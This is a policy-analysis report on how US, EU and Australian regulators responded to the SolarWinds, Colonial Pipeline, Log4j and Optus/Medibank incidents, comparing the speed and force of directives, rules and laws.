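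President Biden signed Executive Order 14144 on 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office. Under its timetable, the acquisition council would have begun amending the contract rules by about mid-June. On 6 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14306, which deleted the whole passage on those amendments. The new order, published as *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), still required NIST to set up a consortium with industry and update its framework, but dropped the instruction for OMB to then add practices from the update to what vendors had to attest. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) read the order as moving cybersecurity responsibilities from the federal government to industry, or removing them altogether.

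The administration still supported some purchasing conditions. The same order asked procurement officials to work towards requiring, by January 2027, that consumer internet-connected devices sold to agencies carry a government security label.

The 2022 and 2023 memoranda stayed in force for another seven months, until OMB withdrew both on 23 January 2026 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05). OMB called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it had rewarded compliance over real investment in security, kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own needs and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and have a policy for judging whether products are safe. They may keep using the form and may ask vendors for a list of a product's components, but neither is required.

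One industry group's reaction casts doubt on the complaint about burden. Steve Lipner, the executive director of SAFECode, an association of companies that promotes secure software development, wrote after the withdrawal that the group had not found the attestation "especially burdensome". He said in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that its main concern had been that the form covered only some of the practices in NIST's framework, and that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet them all. This suggests the burden fell mostly on companies without such a programme, the ones the requirement needed to change.

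"Unproven" is fairer. Agencies had collected signatures for less than two years, with little evidence to support them, so it is hard to know how many companies improved their build systems in order to sign. Both administrations noticed this problem. The Biden administration moved to start checking the forms, and the Trump administration later stopped requiring them.

Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) described a move from a single approach to requirements that each agency tailors. A vendor could now face different demands from different departments, which is the problem the common form was meant to solve. Companies that signed a false form in 2024 or 2025 are presumably still liable, since rescinding the form did not change the False Claims Act.

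The missing contract rule probably mattered most. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) noted that many in the industry had taken the June 2025 order as a sign that the administration disliked the attestations. Because the government had imposed the requirement through memoranda alone, which was faster than amending the contract rules, OMB could cancel it with a two-page memorandum that took effect immediately. If the acquisition council had finished its amendment, repealing it would normally have required another round of notice and comment.

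### The SEC's attempt to make a rule by enforcement

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, took a different approach by suing SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, on 30 October 2023, day 1,051. Charging a security officer personally was unusual.

The SEC alleged, under ordinary securities law, that SolarWinds had misled investors by describing its security practices too favourably and by presenting as hypothetical some risks it knew to be real. Its more ambitious claim relied on a federal requirement, in place since 1977, that listed companies keep internal accounting controls, including controls on who has access to their assets. The SEC argued that SolarWinds' weak cybersecurity was a failure of those controls.

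If a court had ruled for the SEC on this point, the agency could have treated poor security at any listed company as a breach of an existing statute, without proposing a rule or asking Congress for one. Companies would have had to work out from later cases how much security was enough.

A federal judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, including the accounting theory, holding in effect that accounting controls concern financial accounting. The main surviving claim concerned a statement about security on the company's website. In July 2025 the parties told the court they had reached a settlement in principle, subject to the commissioners' approval. On 20 November 2025 the SEC instead dropped the remaining claims permanently. The SEC's official notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), attributes the decision to the commission's discretion and says the decision does not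 necessarily reflect the commission's position on any other case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the filing does not address what changed after July.

Security officers had a reasonable objection to the case. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reported that industry leaders feared the SEC would turn honest internal risk assessments into evidence, which would lead officers to stop writing weaknesses down. A company that records fewer weaknesses will probably fix fewer. But if a company's public statements about security carry no legal risk, customers and investors have little reason to believe them. The dismissal left that disagreement unresolved.

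The SEC had more success with an ordinary rule. In March 2022 it proposed that listed companies disclose serious cyber incidents promptly. It adopted the rule in July 2023, two years and seven months after the SolarWinds breach became public. The rule gives companies four business days to disclose an incident after they decide it is material, meaning important to investors. It only requires disclosure, but it applies to listed companies in every industry.

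## Colonial Pipeline, May 2021, and the pipeline directives and reporting law

The SolarWinds attackers worked in secret, and few people outside the affected organisations noticed any effect. Five months after that attack was disclosed, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, and drivers along the East Coast queued for petrol. The US government responded with TSA's emergency directives to pipeline operators and a 2022 reporting law, for which CISA has not yet finalised the rule.

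### The shutdown and the shortage

Early on 7 May 2021, staff at Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a company computer. DarkSide, a criminal group based in Russia, had copied data and locked machines on the business network. Colonial's chief executive later told Congress that the intruders had used an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and US investigators recovered part of it.

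The attackers are not known to have reached the equipment that runs the pipeline. Colonial shut the pipeline down to keep the attack from spreading to that equipment. TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), the agency's proposal for a permanent rule, reports that 5,500 miles of pipeline were out of service for a week. It also explains that operators often direct deliveries and keep accounts on their business network, so a company that loses that network may have to stop pumping even though its valves and pumps still work.

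Colonial normally carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. On 9 May the Department of Transportation declared a regional emergency. News outlets showed long lines of cars at petrol stations and people filling bags with fuel. Panic buying probably emptied some stations that would otherwise have had enough.

This shortage mattered politically because voters could see it and knew its cause. By contrast, Mirai had blocked websites for a few hours, and SolarWinds had mainly harmed agencies and companies that were reluctant to discuss it. Americans also tend to blame the president for the price and supply of petrol. The shortage embarrassed the government further because TSA was already responsible for pipeline security and had relied on voluntary guidelines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), TSA did not track whether companies followed them.

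It is hard to say how much the fuel queues sped up the response. They explain why officials wanted to act quickly, but TSA could do so only because of a law passed two decades earlier.

### Why an airport agency could give orders to pipelines

Congress created TSA in November 2001, after the September 11 attacks, and placed it in the Department of Transportation. The statute made TSA responsible for security in every form of transport the department then regulated, including pipelines. TSA kept this responsibility when it moved to DHS soon afterwards, so its emergency directives can bind pipeline companies as well as airlines.

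Before 2021, TSA had not used that power to set cybersecurity requirements for pipelines. It had published guidelines, including a 2018 edition that it updated in April 2021, a month before the attack. TSA could draw on these when it needed a text quickly, much as the government drew on NIST's voluntary software framework after SolarWinds.

### The May directive

The 19-day delay for the first directive is measured to its announcement on 27 May. According to a later DHS notice, TSA issued it on 26 May, and it took effect on 28 May, so the delay could also be counted as 18 or 20 days. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines* explained that TSA sent the directive only to the operators of facilities it had deemed critical, and that it bound nobody else.

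Those operators had to report cybersecurity incidents, including unauthorised access to their systems, to CISA within 12 hours of identifying them. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, reports had to cover the potential impact and any response the company was planning or considering, but companies could send missing details later. Each operator's cybersecurity coordinator had to be available to officials at any hour.

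According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), operators had 30 days to finish the required comparison with TSA's guidelines and had to send the results to TSA and CISA. The guidelines stayed voluntary, so a company could report a serious weakness and still comply with the directive. In its announcement, TSA (2021) said it was considering further mandatory measures.

### The July directive

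TSA issued those measures on 19 July, and DHS announced them the next day, 73 days after the start date. The directive took effect on 26 July. It required operators to adopt specified protections against ransomware and other attacks, write a plan for keeping the pipeline running during an intrusion, and have an outside party review the design of their network defences every year. TSA treated the text as security-sensitive, so the public notice only outlines it.

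The Transportation Security Oversight Board, which must ratify TSA's emergency directives, met on 4 August and agreed unanimously that this one should stay in force. It ratified the directive on 17 August, and had ratified the May directive on 3 July. Operators were bound by each directive while the board considered it.

The July directive counts as the sector-wide mandate for Colonial because it required security measures and not just reports. This classification is debatable because the directive covered only critical operators. TSA later estimated that a permanent rule would apply to 115 of about 2,105 pipeline facilities and systems under federal safety regulation. But the Colonial incident showed that one company's failure could cut off fuel to a large region, and TSA chose roughly the operators whose failure could do that. If the class should include every pipeline company, Colonial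 would be a censored case.

TSA can fine operators that break a directive. Press reports in 2021 put the starting amount at around $7,000 a day, which is very little for a company of Colonial's size, although a long violation would cost more. No large fine under the directives appears to have become public. The reporting duty applied from 28 May 2021, day 20, when the May directive took effect. The July directive applied from day 79, with later deadlines for some measures.

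### Complaints and the 2022 rewrite

Pipeline companies objected to the July directive more than to the May one. They complained that TSA had consulted them too briefly, set deadlines they could not meet, and written detailed instructions that suited office computers better than industrial controls. An operator may have to test a patch on old control equipment and then wait for a planned halt in the flow to install it, because a rushed patch could itself interrupt the fuel supply.

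TSA accepted much of this criticism, most clearly in the similar directives it wrote for railways in late 2021. According to the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors, TSA responded to industry pushback by giving railways 24 hours instead of 12 to report an incident, and six months instead of 60 days to complete a response plan. TSA also gave pipeline operators 24 hours to report when it renewed the May directive in 2022.

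In July 2022 TSA rewrote the other pipeline directive around outcomes. It now told operators what their defences had to achieve:

- separating the networks that control the pipeline from business networks, so that either can keep working if attackers compromise the other;
- controlling who can reach critical systems;
- monitoring those systems for intruders;
- reducing the risk from unpatched software.

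Each operator wrote its own plan for reaching these outcomes and had to follow it once TSA approved it. An operator that could not safely patch an old controller could propose to isolate it instead.

This approach requires TSA to have staff who can judge whether each plan is good enough, and it can leave two companies with similar pipelines under different obligations. But it avoids having to write one set of instructions for very different equipment. TSA used it again in the permanent rule, and its surface policy chief told Inside Cybersecurity (2025) that the agency was open to letting the operator "tell us how you're going to protect your systems".

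TSA has reissued the directives each year, usually with changes. For example, the fourth revision of the May directive keeps the three original duties but calls for enough alternate coordinators that one is always available. Congress's audit office, GAO, said in late 2024 that TSA had issued, revised and extended five directives for pipelines and railways. The Congressional Research Service counts more than twenty, presumably because it treats each reissue as a new directive. The pipeline directives were still in force in June 2026, five years after the emergency that prompted them.

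### The permanent rule

TSA began work on a permanent replacement in November 2022 by asking for public comments. It published the proposed rule on 7 November 2024, three and a half years after the shutdown. The rule would cover about 293 organisations, including 73 freight railways, 34 passenger railways and transit agencies, and 71 bus companies. The bus companies would only have to report incidents.

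Pipeline and rail operators would need a cyber risk management programme approved by TSA. Each year they would have to compare their defences with a target set partly by the rule. They would also need a plan that names an accountable executive, lists the most critical systems and describes how the company protects and monitors them, and a schedule of assessments by people with no financial interest in the result. Most of this resembles what the directives already require of pipelines.

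TSA estimated the total cost at about $2.2 billion over ten years, after discounting later costs. Pipelines account for $580 million of that, or roughly $5 million per operator. TSA did not claim to know how many attacks the rule would prevent. It argued that segmented networks, backups and continuous monitoring would limit the damage from an intrusion, and that voluntary measures might not be enough.

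TSA had not finished the cyber rule by June 2026. DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) lists three rules that TSA intended to issue that fiscal year, covering remote applications for identity cards, drones, and background checks for transport workers, but not the cyber rule. Congress had set a deadline of August 2008 for the background checks, but the cyber rule has no statutory deadline. It was presumably still pending in December 2026.

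The change of administration probably hurt the TSA rule. The Coast Guard, another DHS agency, proposed cybersecurity rules for ships and ports in February 2024 and published the final version on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. TSA's proposal was still open for comment. Since then, agencies have worked under an executive order that directs them to find regulations to cut. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether the order has affected the TSA rule, but warns that the order could delay both that rule and CISA's reporting rule and narrow what they cover.

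### The reporting law

The May directive required critical pipeline operators to report cyber incidents to CISA, and legislators wanted reports from other industries too. SolarWinds had shown how little the government learned when reporting was voluntary, and Colonial widened support for making it mandatory. An attempt to attach a reporting duty to the annual defence bill failed in December 2021. Congress then included the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in a government spending bill, which President Biden signed on 15 March 2022, ten months after the Colonial shutdown. Russia had invaded Ukraine by then, and according to SC Media, fear of related cyberattacks on the United States had added urgency.

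The law requires a covered organisation to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Colonial would have had to file both kinds of report. The law leaves CISA to define by rule which organisations are covered and which incidents they must report.

| Stage | Date | Time since previous stage | Time since 8 May 2021 |
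|---|---|---|---|
| President signs the law | 15 March 2022 | 10 months | 10 months |
| CISA publishes the proposed rule | 4 April 2024 | 2 years 1 month | 2 years 11 months |
| Statutory deadline for the final rule passes | 4 October 2025 | 1 year 6 months | 4 years 5 months |
| CISA sends the final rule to the White House | 1 October 2026 | 1 year | 5 years 5 months |
| Rule still under review | 10 November 2026 | 1 month | 5 years 6 months |

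Congress wrote much of this delay into the law by giving CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA published its proposal only 20 days late. Even if it had met the October 2025 deadline for the final rule, the rule would have appeared almost four and a half years after the Colonial attack. By early December 2026 the final rule was 14 months overdue, which was about a fifth of the total wait.

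The targets that CISA missed after October 2025 were its own. DHS's regulatory plan set a May 2026 target for the final rule. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reported that in July the government moved the target to September. CISA sent the text to the White House on October 1.

Besides answering critical comments and coping with the DHS shutdown, CISA held further public meetings in 2026. It had also lost many staff. Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, reported that the agency was preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild core teams while it finished the rule. How much each of these factors delayed the rule is unclear, and an administration that wanted fewer regulations had little reason to hurry.

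The law firm Wiley, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (October 2026), advised companies to request meetings with White House officials quickly, because many final rules clear this review within a few weeks. The final rule appears not to have been published by early December, two months into the review. DHS classes it as a major rule, and such rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication. Even if it were published in the first week of December, it would normally not bind companies until February 2027, about five years and nine months after the attack.

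Until then, most companies can decide whether to tell CISA about an attack. The pipeline and rail operators have had to do so under TSA's directives since 2021. Mascellino's November statement that only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA overlooks them.

### Who would have to report

CISA's proposal would cover an estimated 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors. An organisation in these sectors would be covered if it exceeded the government's small-business size limit for its industry. Some smaller ones, including hospitals, communications providers and certain defence contractors, would be covered because of what they do. The defence contractors are the largest of these groups, at 72,000, and already report incidents to the Defense Department.

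Critics concentrated on the size test, because the 16 sectors are broad enough to include hotels, food producers and shopping centres. A large company could therefore have to report even if an attack on it would threaten no essential service. Business groups also argued that the proposal duplicated other reporting rules. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, pointed out that a utility may have to report the same incident to several federal agencies, each with its own definition and deadline. The proposal exempts a company that already sends substantially similar information to another regulator, but only if that regulator has a formal agreement with CISA. Legislators and companies objected that CISA had defined "similar" so strictly that few existing rules would qualify.

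There is a good case for wide coverage. CISA wants the reports to recognise a campaign early and warn other targets, and attackers often begin with companies that would not be considered critical. The average cost is also low. The Congressional Research Service puts the cost to industry at $1.4 billion over 11 years, or about $4,400 per organisation, compared with about $5 million for a pipeline operator under TSA's proposed rule. Most organisations would rarely have anything to report. However, the average doesn't reflect the burden on a company during an attack, when its staff might have to file several reports in three days while trying to restore its systems.

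Enforcement would be slow. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it must first ask for information. It can then issue a subpoena and, if the company ignores that, refer the matter to the Attorney General. A federal contractor could also lose its eligibility for government work. Companies that report would get some legal protection, since the government could not release their reports under freedom-of-information law or use them as evidence in enforcement actions.

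The final rule may well be narrower than the proposal. The Trump administration's March 2026 cybersecurity strategy called for aligning the law with "industry preferences to reduce regulatory burden". National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CISA has not published the final text, so nobody outside the government knows how many of the 316,000 organisations it will still cover.

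Even a broad final rule would not be a sector-wide mandate, since a company with no defences at all could comply with it.

### One attack, two channels

The Colonial case allows a comparison between emergency powers and new legislation because the same attack prompted the use of both. TSA used an existing emergency power to impose reporting duties after 19 days and security controls after 73. Congress passed a new statute that needed a rule, and after more than 2,000 days the statute had not produced an enforceable duty to report, which is easier to meet than a requirement for security controls.

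The comparison is not entirely fair to CISA. TSA gave orders to a small group of companies that it had already identified, whereas CISA had to decide which organisations in 16 sectors to cover. A rule for 316,000 organisations attracts more opposition than one for about a hundred, and gives an agency more reason to get the details right.

TSA's record allows a better comparison because the agency, the sector and most of the requirements are the same. TSA imposed security controls on critical pipelines by directive in 73 days. It took three and a half years to propose largely the same controls through notice and comment, and had not adopted them by June 2026. The legal procedure seems to explain much of the difference in speed.

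Acting quickly also had disadvantages. TSA took a year to revise the July directive into a form operators considered workable, and it might have avoided some early mistakes by consulting operators first. The directives also expire unless they are renewed each year, so a future administrator could let them lapse without a proposal or public comment, much as OMB ended the software attestations with a short memorandum.

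The directives may have delayed the permanent rule. Pipelines have some protection while the directives remain in force, so TSA loses little by waiting. This can only be part of the explanation, since CISA missed its deadline even though it had no temporary measure for other industries.

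## Log4j, December 2021, and the patch orders and EU product law

Log4j is a free piece of software that programmers around the world had built into their own products. When a serious flaw in it became public in December 2021, many organisations did not know whether they were running Log4j. Nobody could list the systems that used it, as TSA had been able to do with the pipelines it wanted to protect.

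### How the flaw worked

Log4j records what a program does, such as each failed login and the username entered. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation. In 2013 they accepted a contributed feature that let Log4j fetch outside data while writing an entry. If the text being recorded contained a fetch instruction, Log4j carried it out, even when the text came from a stranger. An attacker without a password could type one line into a login box and make Log4j download code from the attacker's server and run it.

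The flaw also affected programs that did not contain Log4j. Log4j is a Java library, but websites written in other languages often pass what visitors type to Java systems behind them.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) traces how the flaw became public. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it privately on 24 November. Apache's volunteers wrote the fix in public, as open-source projects usually do, and on 9 December a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on the messaging service WeChat. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had spotted the flaw by reading the unfinished fix, but could not confirm this. Apache released the fixed version on 10 December. This report uses 9 December as the start date.

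Defenders then had to find Log4j in their systems. Apache does not know who uses it, and it was often buried in a component of another product, where ordinary scans missed it. Researchers also kept finding related flaws, so Apache issued three more versions before the end of the month. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on the problem, roughly sixteen years of work for one person.

The damage was smaller than experts had feared. By July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, although it cautioned that nobody collects reliable figures. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Voters saw nothing like the fuel queues of May 2021, which may be one reason Congress passed no law in response.

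### An order on the first day

On 10 December, one day after the start date, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to deal with it (Vumetric, *CISA orders federal agencies to patch Log4Shell by December 24th*, 2021).

Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which CISA issued on 3 November, gave the catalogue legal force by ordering agencies to repair every listed flaw by the date CISA set for it. CISA lists a flaw once it has an official identifier, attackers are using it and a clear remedy exists. Log4j met all three conditions on 10 December. Because CISA had issued the directive five weeks earlier, it could require agencies to fix Log4j by adding the flaw to the catalogue.

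A second order followed on 17 December, day 8. CISA's *ED 22-02* (2021) explains why the catalogue was not enough. Apache had fixed Log4j, but an agency running a vendor's product had to wait for that vendor to update it, and many vendors had not. By 5 pm on 23 December, agencies had to identify every system that accepted input from the internet and check its software against a public list of affected products. They then had to patch each affected program, apply a temporary protection or take it off the network. They also had to assume that attackers had entered the affected systems, and to report to CISA by 28 December.

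The emergency directive brought the catalogue's deadline forward by only one day. It mainly told agencies what to do when no patch existed. CISA later closed the emergency directive and left the remaining repairs to be made under the standing directive.

The catalogue entry is the better choice for the first binding order because it gave agencies a new duty and a new deadline. If the order must be a newly written directive, the first one came on day 8. Neither order covered private companies.

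### The FTC's warning

On 4 January 2022, day 26, the FTC (2022) warned companies that failing to take reasonable steps against known software flaws could breach existing law, namely the Federal Trade Commission Act or, for financial firms, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. It cited the credit bureau Equifax, which had left a known flaw unpatched and exposed the personal information of 147 million people. Equifax agreed to pay $700 million to settle the resulting federal and state cases.

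The FTC could move this quickly because it made no new rule, but that also means its warning is not binding. The warning set no deadline, and companies still had to judge which steps were reasonable. The word "reasonable" had already caused the FTC trouble in the LabMD case. The threat may well have persuaded some boards to pay for the work, but no FTC case over Log4j appears to have become public.

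The FTC also acknowledged that volunteers, often without adequate resources, maintain much of the software the internet depends on. The agency can do little about this, because penalizing a company for failing to patch does not help the people who wrote the code.

### Whether agencies obeyed

At least one agency missed the emergency directive's deadline by more than five weeks. CISA's *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester* (2022) describes an unnamed civilian agency whose remote-desktop server still had the Log4j flaw in February 2022, although the vendor had released an update in December. The attackers installed software to mine cryptocurrency, stole passwords and reached the server that controls accounts across the network. CISA noticed suspicious traffic in April and sent a team in June.

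Evidence from one agency doesn't show how common such failures were. CISA committed to giving the White House budget office a status report on all agencies by 15 February 2022, but does not appear to have published it. In 2023 CISA said that agencies were fixing flaws in the catalogue nine days sooner, on average, than other flaws. This suggests the directive had some effect, though CISA was assessing its own programme.

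The inspector general's September 2026 audit found that most agencies missed a deadline, but it is limited evidence about patching because it examined a later directive on cloud settings. Starks reported that the neglected settings included multifactor authentication and a block on outdated login methods. Such changes affect how every employee signs in, so an agency may resist them more than a software update. The auditors' legal conclusion also applies to patch orders, because CISA issues all its binding operational directives under the same statute and has no more power to enforce one than another.

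### The 2026 patching directive

CISA replaced the 2021 directive in June 2026 with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. The old directive applied only to flaws in the catalogue. The new one, reprinted by the threat-intelligence company Red Sky Alliance, covers all publicly identified flaws and sets each deadline by a combination of risk factors. Agencies must repair the most dangerous flaws within three days and check for signs that attackers have already broken in. The least dangerous can wait until the system's next major upgrade. One reason CISA gave was that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch and the first attacks.

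Log4j on a public web server would count among the most dangerous cases, so an agency today would presumably have three days to patch it, compared with two weeks in 2021. CISA was already setting very short deadlines in October, giving agencies until that Thursday to repair flaws that could let hackers take over government web servers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*).

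Three days is a short deadline for an agency that must first find the software. The three days start when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it on one of its machines, whichever comes first, so an agency that does not know it has the software can miss the deadline without realising it. The directive tries to address this by requiring agencies to identify and label every machine that outsiders can reach.

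The new timetable binds agencies from 7 December 2026. It carries no penalties either. Agencies must write their own enforcement procedures, and CISA reports on their progress once a year. Cloud companies may face more pressure than agencies, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for government use, requires them to adopt matching rules by the same date. A provider that loses its certification could lose federal customers.

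### The Cyber Resilience Act

None of these measures changed how companies build products that contain other people's code. The United States left that to the software rules already under way after SolarWinds. The European Union addressed it with the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. The act excludes products with their own safety regimes, such as cars and medical devices.

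| Step | Date | Delay from 9 December 2021 | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log4j enters CISA's catalogue | 10 December 2021 | 1 day | US civilian agencies |
| Emergency Directive 22-02 | 17 December 2021 | 8 days | US civilian agencies |
| European Commission proposes the Act | 15 September 2022 | 9 months | Nobody |
| EU adopts the Act | 23 October 2024 | 2 years 10 months | Nobody yet (in force 10 December 2024) |
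| Reporting duties start | 11 September 2026 | 4 years 9 months | Manufacturers |
| Main duties start | 11 December 2027 | 6 years | Manufacturers, importers and distributors |

A manufacturer will have to sell its product without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. It must then fix new flaws through free updates, normally for at least five years. It must take care that components made by others, whether free or paid, do not weaken the product. It must also keep a software bill of materials, which lists the components in its software.

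That list most directly addresses what went wrong in 2021, but it may leave out components like Log4j. The Act only requires it to cover the top level, meaning the components the manufacturer itself chose, and Log4j was often buried further down. The manufacturer must show the list to regulators on request but need not give it to customers. If a similar flaw appeared, a hospital would still have to ask each vendor whether its product was affected, although the vendor should be able to answer sooner.

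Under the EU law, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours and send fuller details within three days. Security researchers objected that governments would hold information about unrepaired flaws, which spies could steal or officials could misuse. The Cyber Safety Review Board had the same worry about China's law, which requires companies to report flaws to the state. The EU rule is narrower because it covers only flaws that attackers are already using, but the objection still has some force.

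Open-source foundations feared that the 2022 proposal would make volunteers liable for code they gave away. The final Act exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially. Foundations that support such software have a few light duties and face no fines, and Apache would probably be one of them. The Board concluded that a review by someone with the right security experience could have caught the flaw in 2013, but that the volunteers did not have the resources for one. A legal duty on the volunteers would not have provided those resources. The Act puts the cost on the companies that profit from the code. They can afford such a review, but the Act cannot make them share the results or pay the volunteers.

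Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and national authorities can take a product off the market. The article on fines starts to apply on 11 December 2027, together with the main duties, so it is doubtful that anyone could fine a manufacturer under the Act for a late report before then. That date is therefore the compliance date, six years after the start date. Products already on the market are exempt from the security duties unless the manufacturer substantially changes them, so many of the old copies of Log4j will never come under the Act.

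The EU does not appear to have postponed either date as of early December 2026. The later one could still slip, as the start of the radio-equipment requirements did, because the Act depends on about forty new technical standards. Without a finished standard, the maker of a browser or password manager has to hire an outside assessor instead of certifying its own product, and there may be too few assessors.

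### How much of the Act came from Log4j

Log4j probably had little influence on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced the Act in a speech on 15 September 2021, 85 days before the flaw became public. When the Commission published its proposal a year later, its main examples included the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 and the 2021 attack through Kaseya, a maker of network software. The Act's requirement for a list of software components was not a response to Log4j either, since the US government had published a minimum standard for such lists in July 2021.

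Log4j may have had more influence on the Act's scope. Earlier EU statements had concentrated on connected devices, as the laws after Mirai did. The Commission was still deciding how far to cover software sold separately when thousands of companies found Log4j in their systems, and its proposal included such software. The incident must at least have made that choice easier to defend, though the Commission might have made it anyway.

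The Act does not meet the definition of a rule already in progress, because the formal proposal came nine months after the incident. In substance it nearly does, since the EU had announced it before the incident, so the two years and ten months from the incident to adoption are weak evidence of how fast the EU reacts to an attack. Counting from the announcement, the EU took just over three years to adopt the Act and will take more than six to apply it in full, which is a fairer measure of how fast it regulates a whole class of products. If the Act did not count as a response to Log4j, the case would be censored, because no other law requires software companies in general to keep track of the components they use.

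## Optus and Medibank, 2022, and Australia's higher penalties

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will take full effect six years after the Log4j flaw became public, partly because it creates new duties for manufacturers. Australia changed its law within three months of two large thefts of personal data. Parliament raised the maximum penalty for breaking a duty companies already had, without adding a new security duty.

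### The two breaches

Optus, one of Australia's largest telephone companies, announced on 22 September 2022 that an intruder had accessed its customer records. Lawyers Weekly's *Judge flags merging Optus data breach proceedings* reports that the intrusion occurred on 17–20 September and affected about 9.8 million current and former customers. The intruder published the details of about 10,000 of them.

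The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, puts the number of people affected by the Optus breach at 9.5 million. OAIC's *Australian Information Commissioner takes civil penalty action against Optus* lists exposed names, birth dates, home addresses, and the numbers of passports, driving licences and Medicare (public health care) cards. Fraudsters need these details to open accounts in other people's names, and a birth date is much harder to replace than a password.

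Medibank, a health insurer, announced on 13 October that it had found intruders in its network. OAIC (2024) reports that the breach affected 9.7 million people. According to AustLII's *Litigation and Investigations*, a legal reference page, Medibank refused to pay a ransom and the attackers then released customers' health claims in stages. The harm went beyond fraud because a claim can reveal what treatment someone had.

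Each breach affected a number of people equal to more than a third of Australia's population. The delays below run from 22 September, when the Optus breach became public. Counting from Medibank's announcement would shorten each by three weeks.

Regulators later alleged that both companies had made basic mistakes. The telecoms regulator says a coding error exposed customer records through a little-used Optus web address, and that Optus had fixed the same error on its main site a year earlier. The OAIC says Medibank's attackers used a contractor's stolen password to log in to a remote-access system that required no other proof of identity, much as Colonial Pipeline's attackers had. No court has yet ruled on either allegation.

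### Higher penalties in 81 days

On 12 October, the day before Medibank's announcement, Attorney-General Mark Dreyfus said the government might bring forward urgent changes to the Privacy Act. The government introduced a bill two weeks later.

| Step | Date | Delay from 22 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Government introduces the penalties bill | 26 October 2022 | 34 days |
| Parliament passes it | 28 November 2022 | 67 days |
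| Bill receives royal assent | 12 December 2022 | 81 days |
| Higher penalties take effect | 13 December 2022 | 82 days |
| Cyber Security Act becomes law | 29 November 2024 | 2 years 2 months |
| Duty to report ransom payments starts | 30 May 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| Security rules for smart devices start | March 2026 | 3 years 5 months |

The *Privacy Legislation Amendment (Enforcement and Other Measures) Act 2022* raised the maximum penalty for a company from A$2.22 million per contravention to the greater of A$50 million and three times what the company gained from the conduct. If the court cannot determine the gain, 30% of the company's turnover during the breach period or twelve months, whichever is longer, replaces the three-times figure.

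A company rarely gains a measurable sum by neglecting its security, so the turnover test is likely to matter most. Medibank's revenue was A$7.1 billion in the year to June 2022, and 30% of that is about A$2.1 billion.

The Act also let the regulator, the OAIC, demand documents about a suspected breach without first opening a formal investigation, fine companies that withheld them, and share what it learned with other authorities. The OAIC could also order a company to hire an independent adviser to review its practices. But it still had to ask a court to impose the large penalties.

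The Act is the first binding order in this case. Its higher penalties applied to conduct from 13 December 2022, so day 82 is also the compliance date.

### Why Parliament could move so fast

The bill changed penalties and enforcement powers in the Privacy Act, which already required organisations to take reasonable steps to protect personal information. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Amendments to Privacy Act to increase penalties for privacy breaches* (2022), the higher penalties would not change government agencies' existing obligations. Legislators therefore did not have to decide which technical measures companies needed, which companies to cover or how long to give them to prepare. The US reporting law that followed Colonial Pipeline left such questions to an agency, which is still working on them.

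Much of the text also existed before the breach. The Parliamentary Library briefing *Privacy Legislation Amendment (Enforcement and Other Measures) Bill 2022* (Lai, 2022) traces the higher penalties to July 2019, when the competition regulator recommended that privacy penalties match those in consumer law. The previous government published a draft bill in October 2021, with a lower ceiling of A$10 million, three times the benefit or 10% of turnover, but never introduced it. The 2022 bill reused several of the draft's provisions on the privacy regulator's powers. The government set the same penalty amounts as in a consumer-law bill that Parliament passed that same week.

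The Act does not quite count as a rule already in progress, because nobody had introduced it in Parliament before the breach. But the change took almost three and a half years from the 2019 recommendation, so the case does not show that Australia can design a privacy penalty from scratch in 81 days. The Optus breach probably explains why Parliament acted in late 2022 and why it set a maximum penalty five times that in the 2021 draft.

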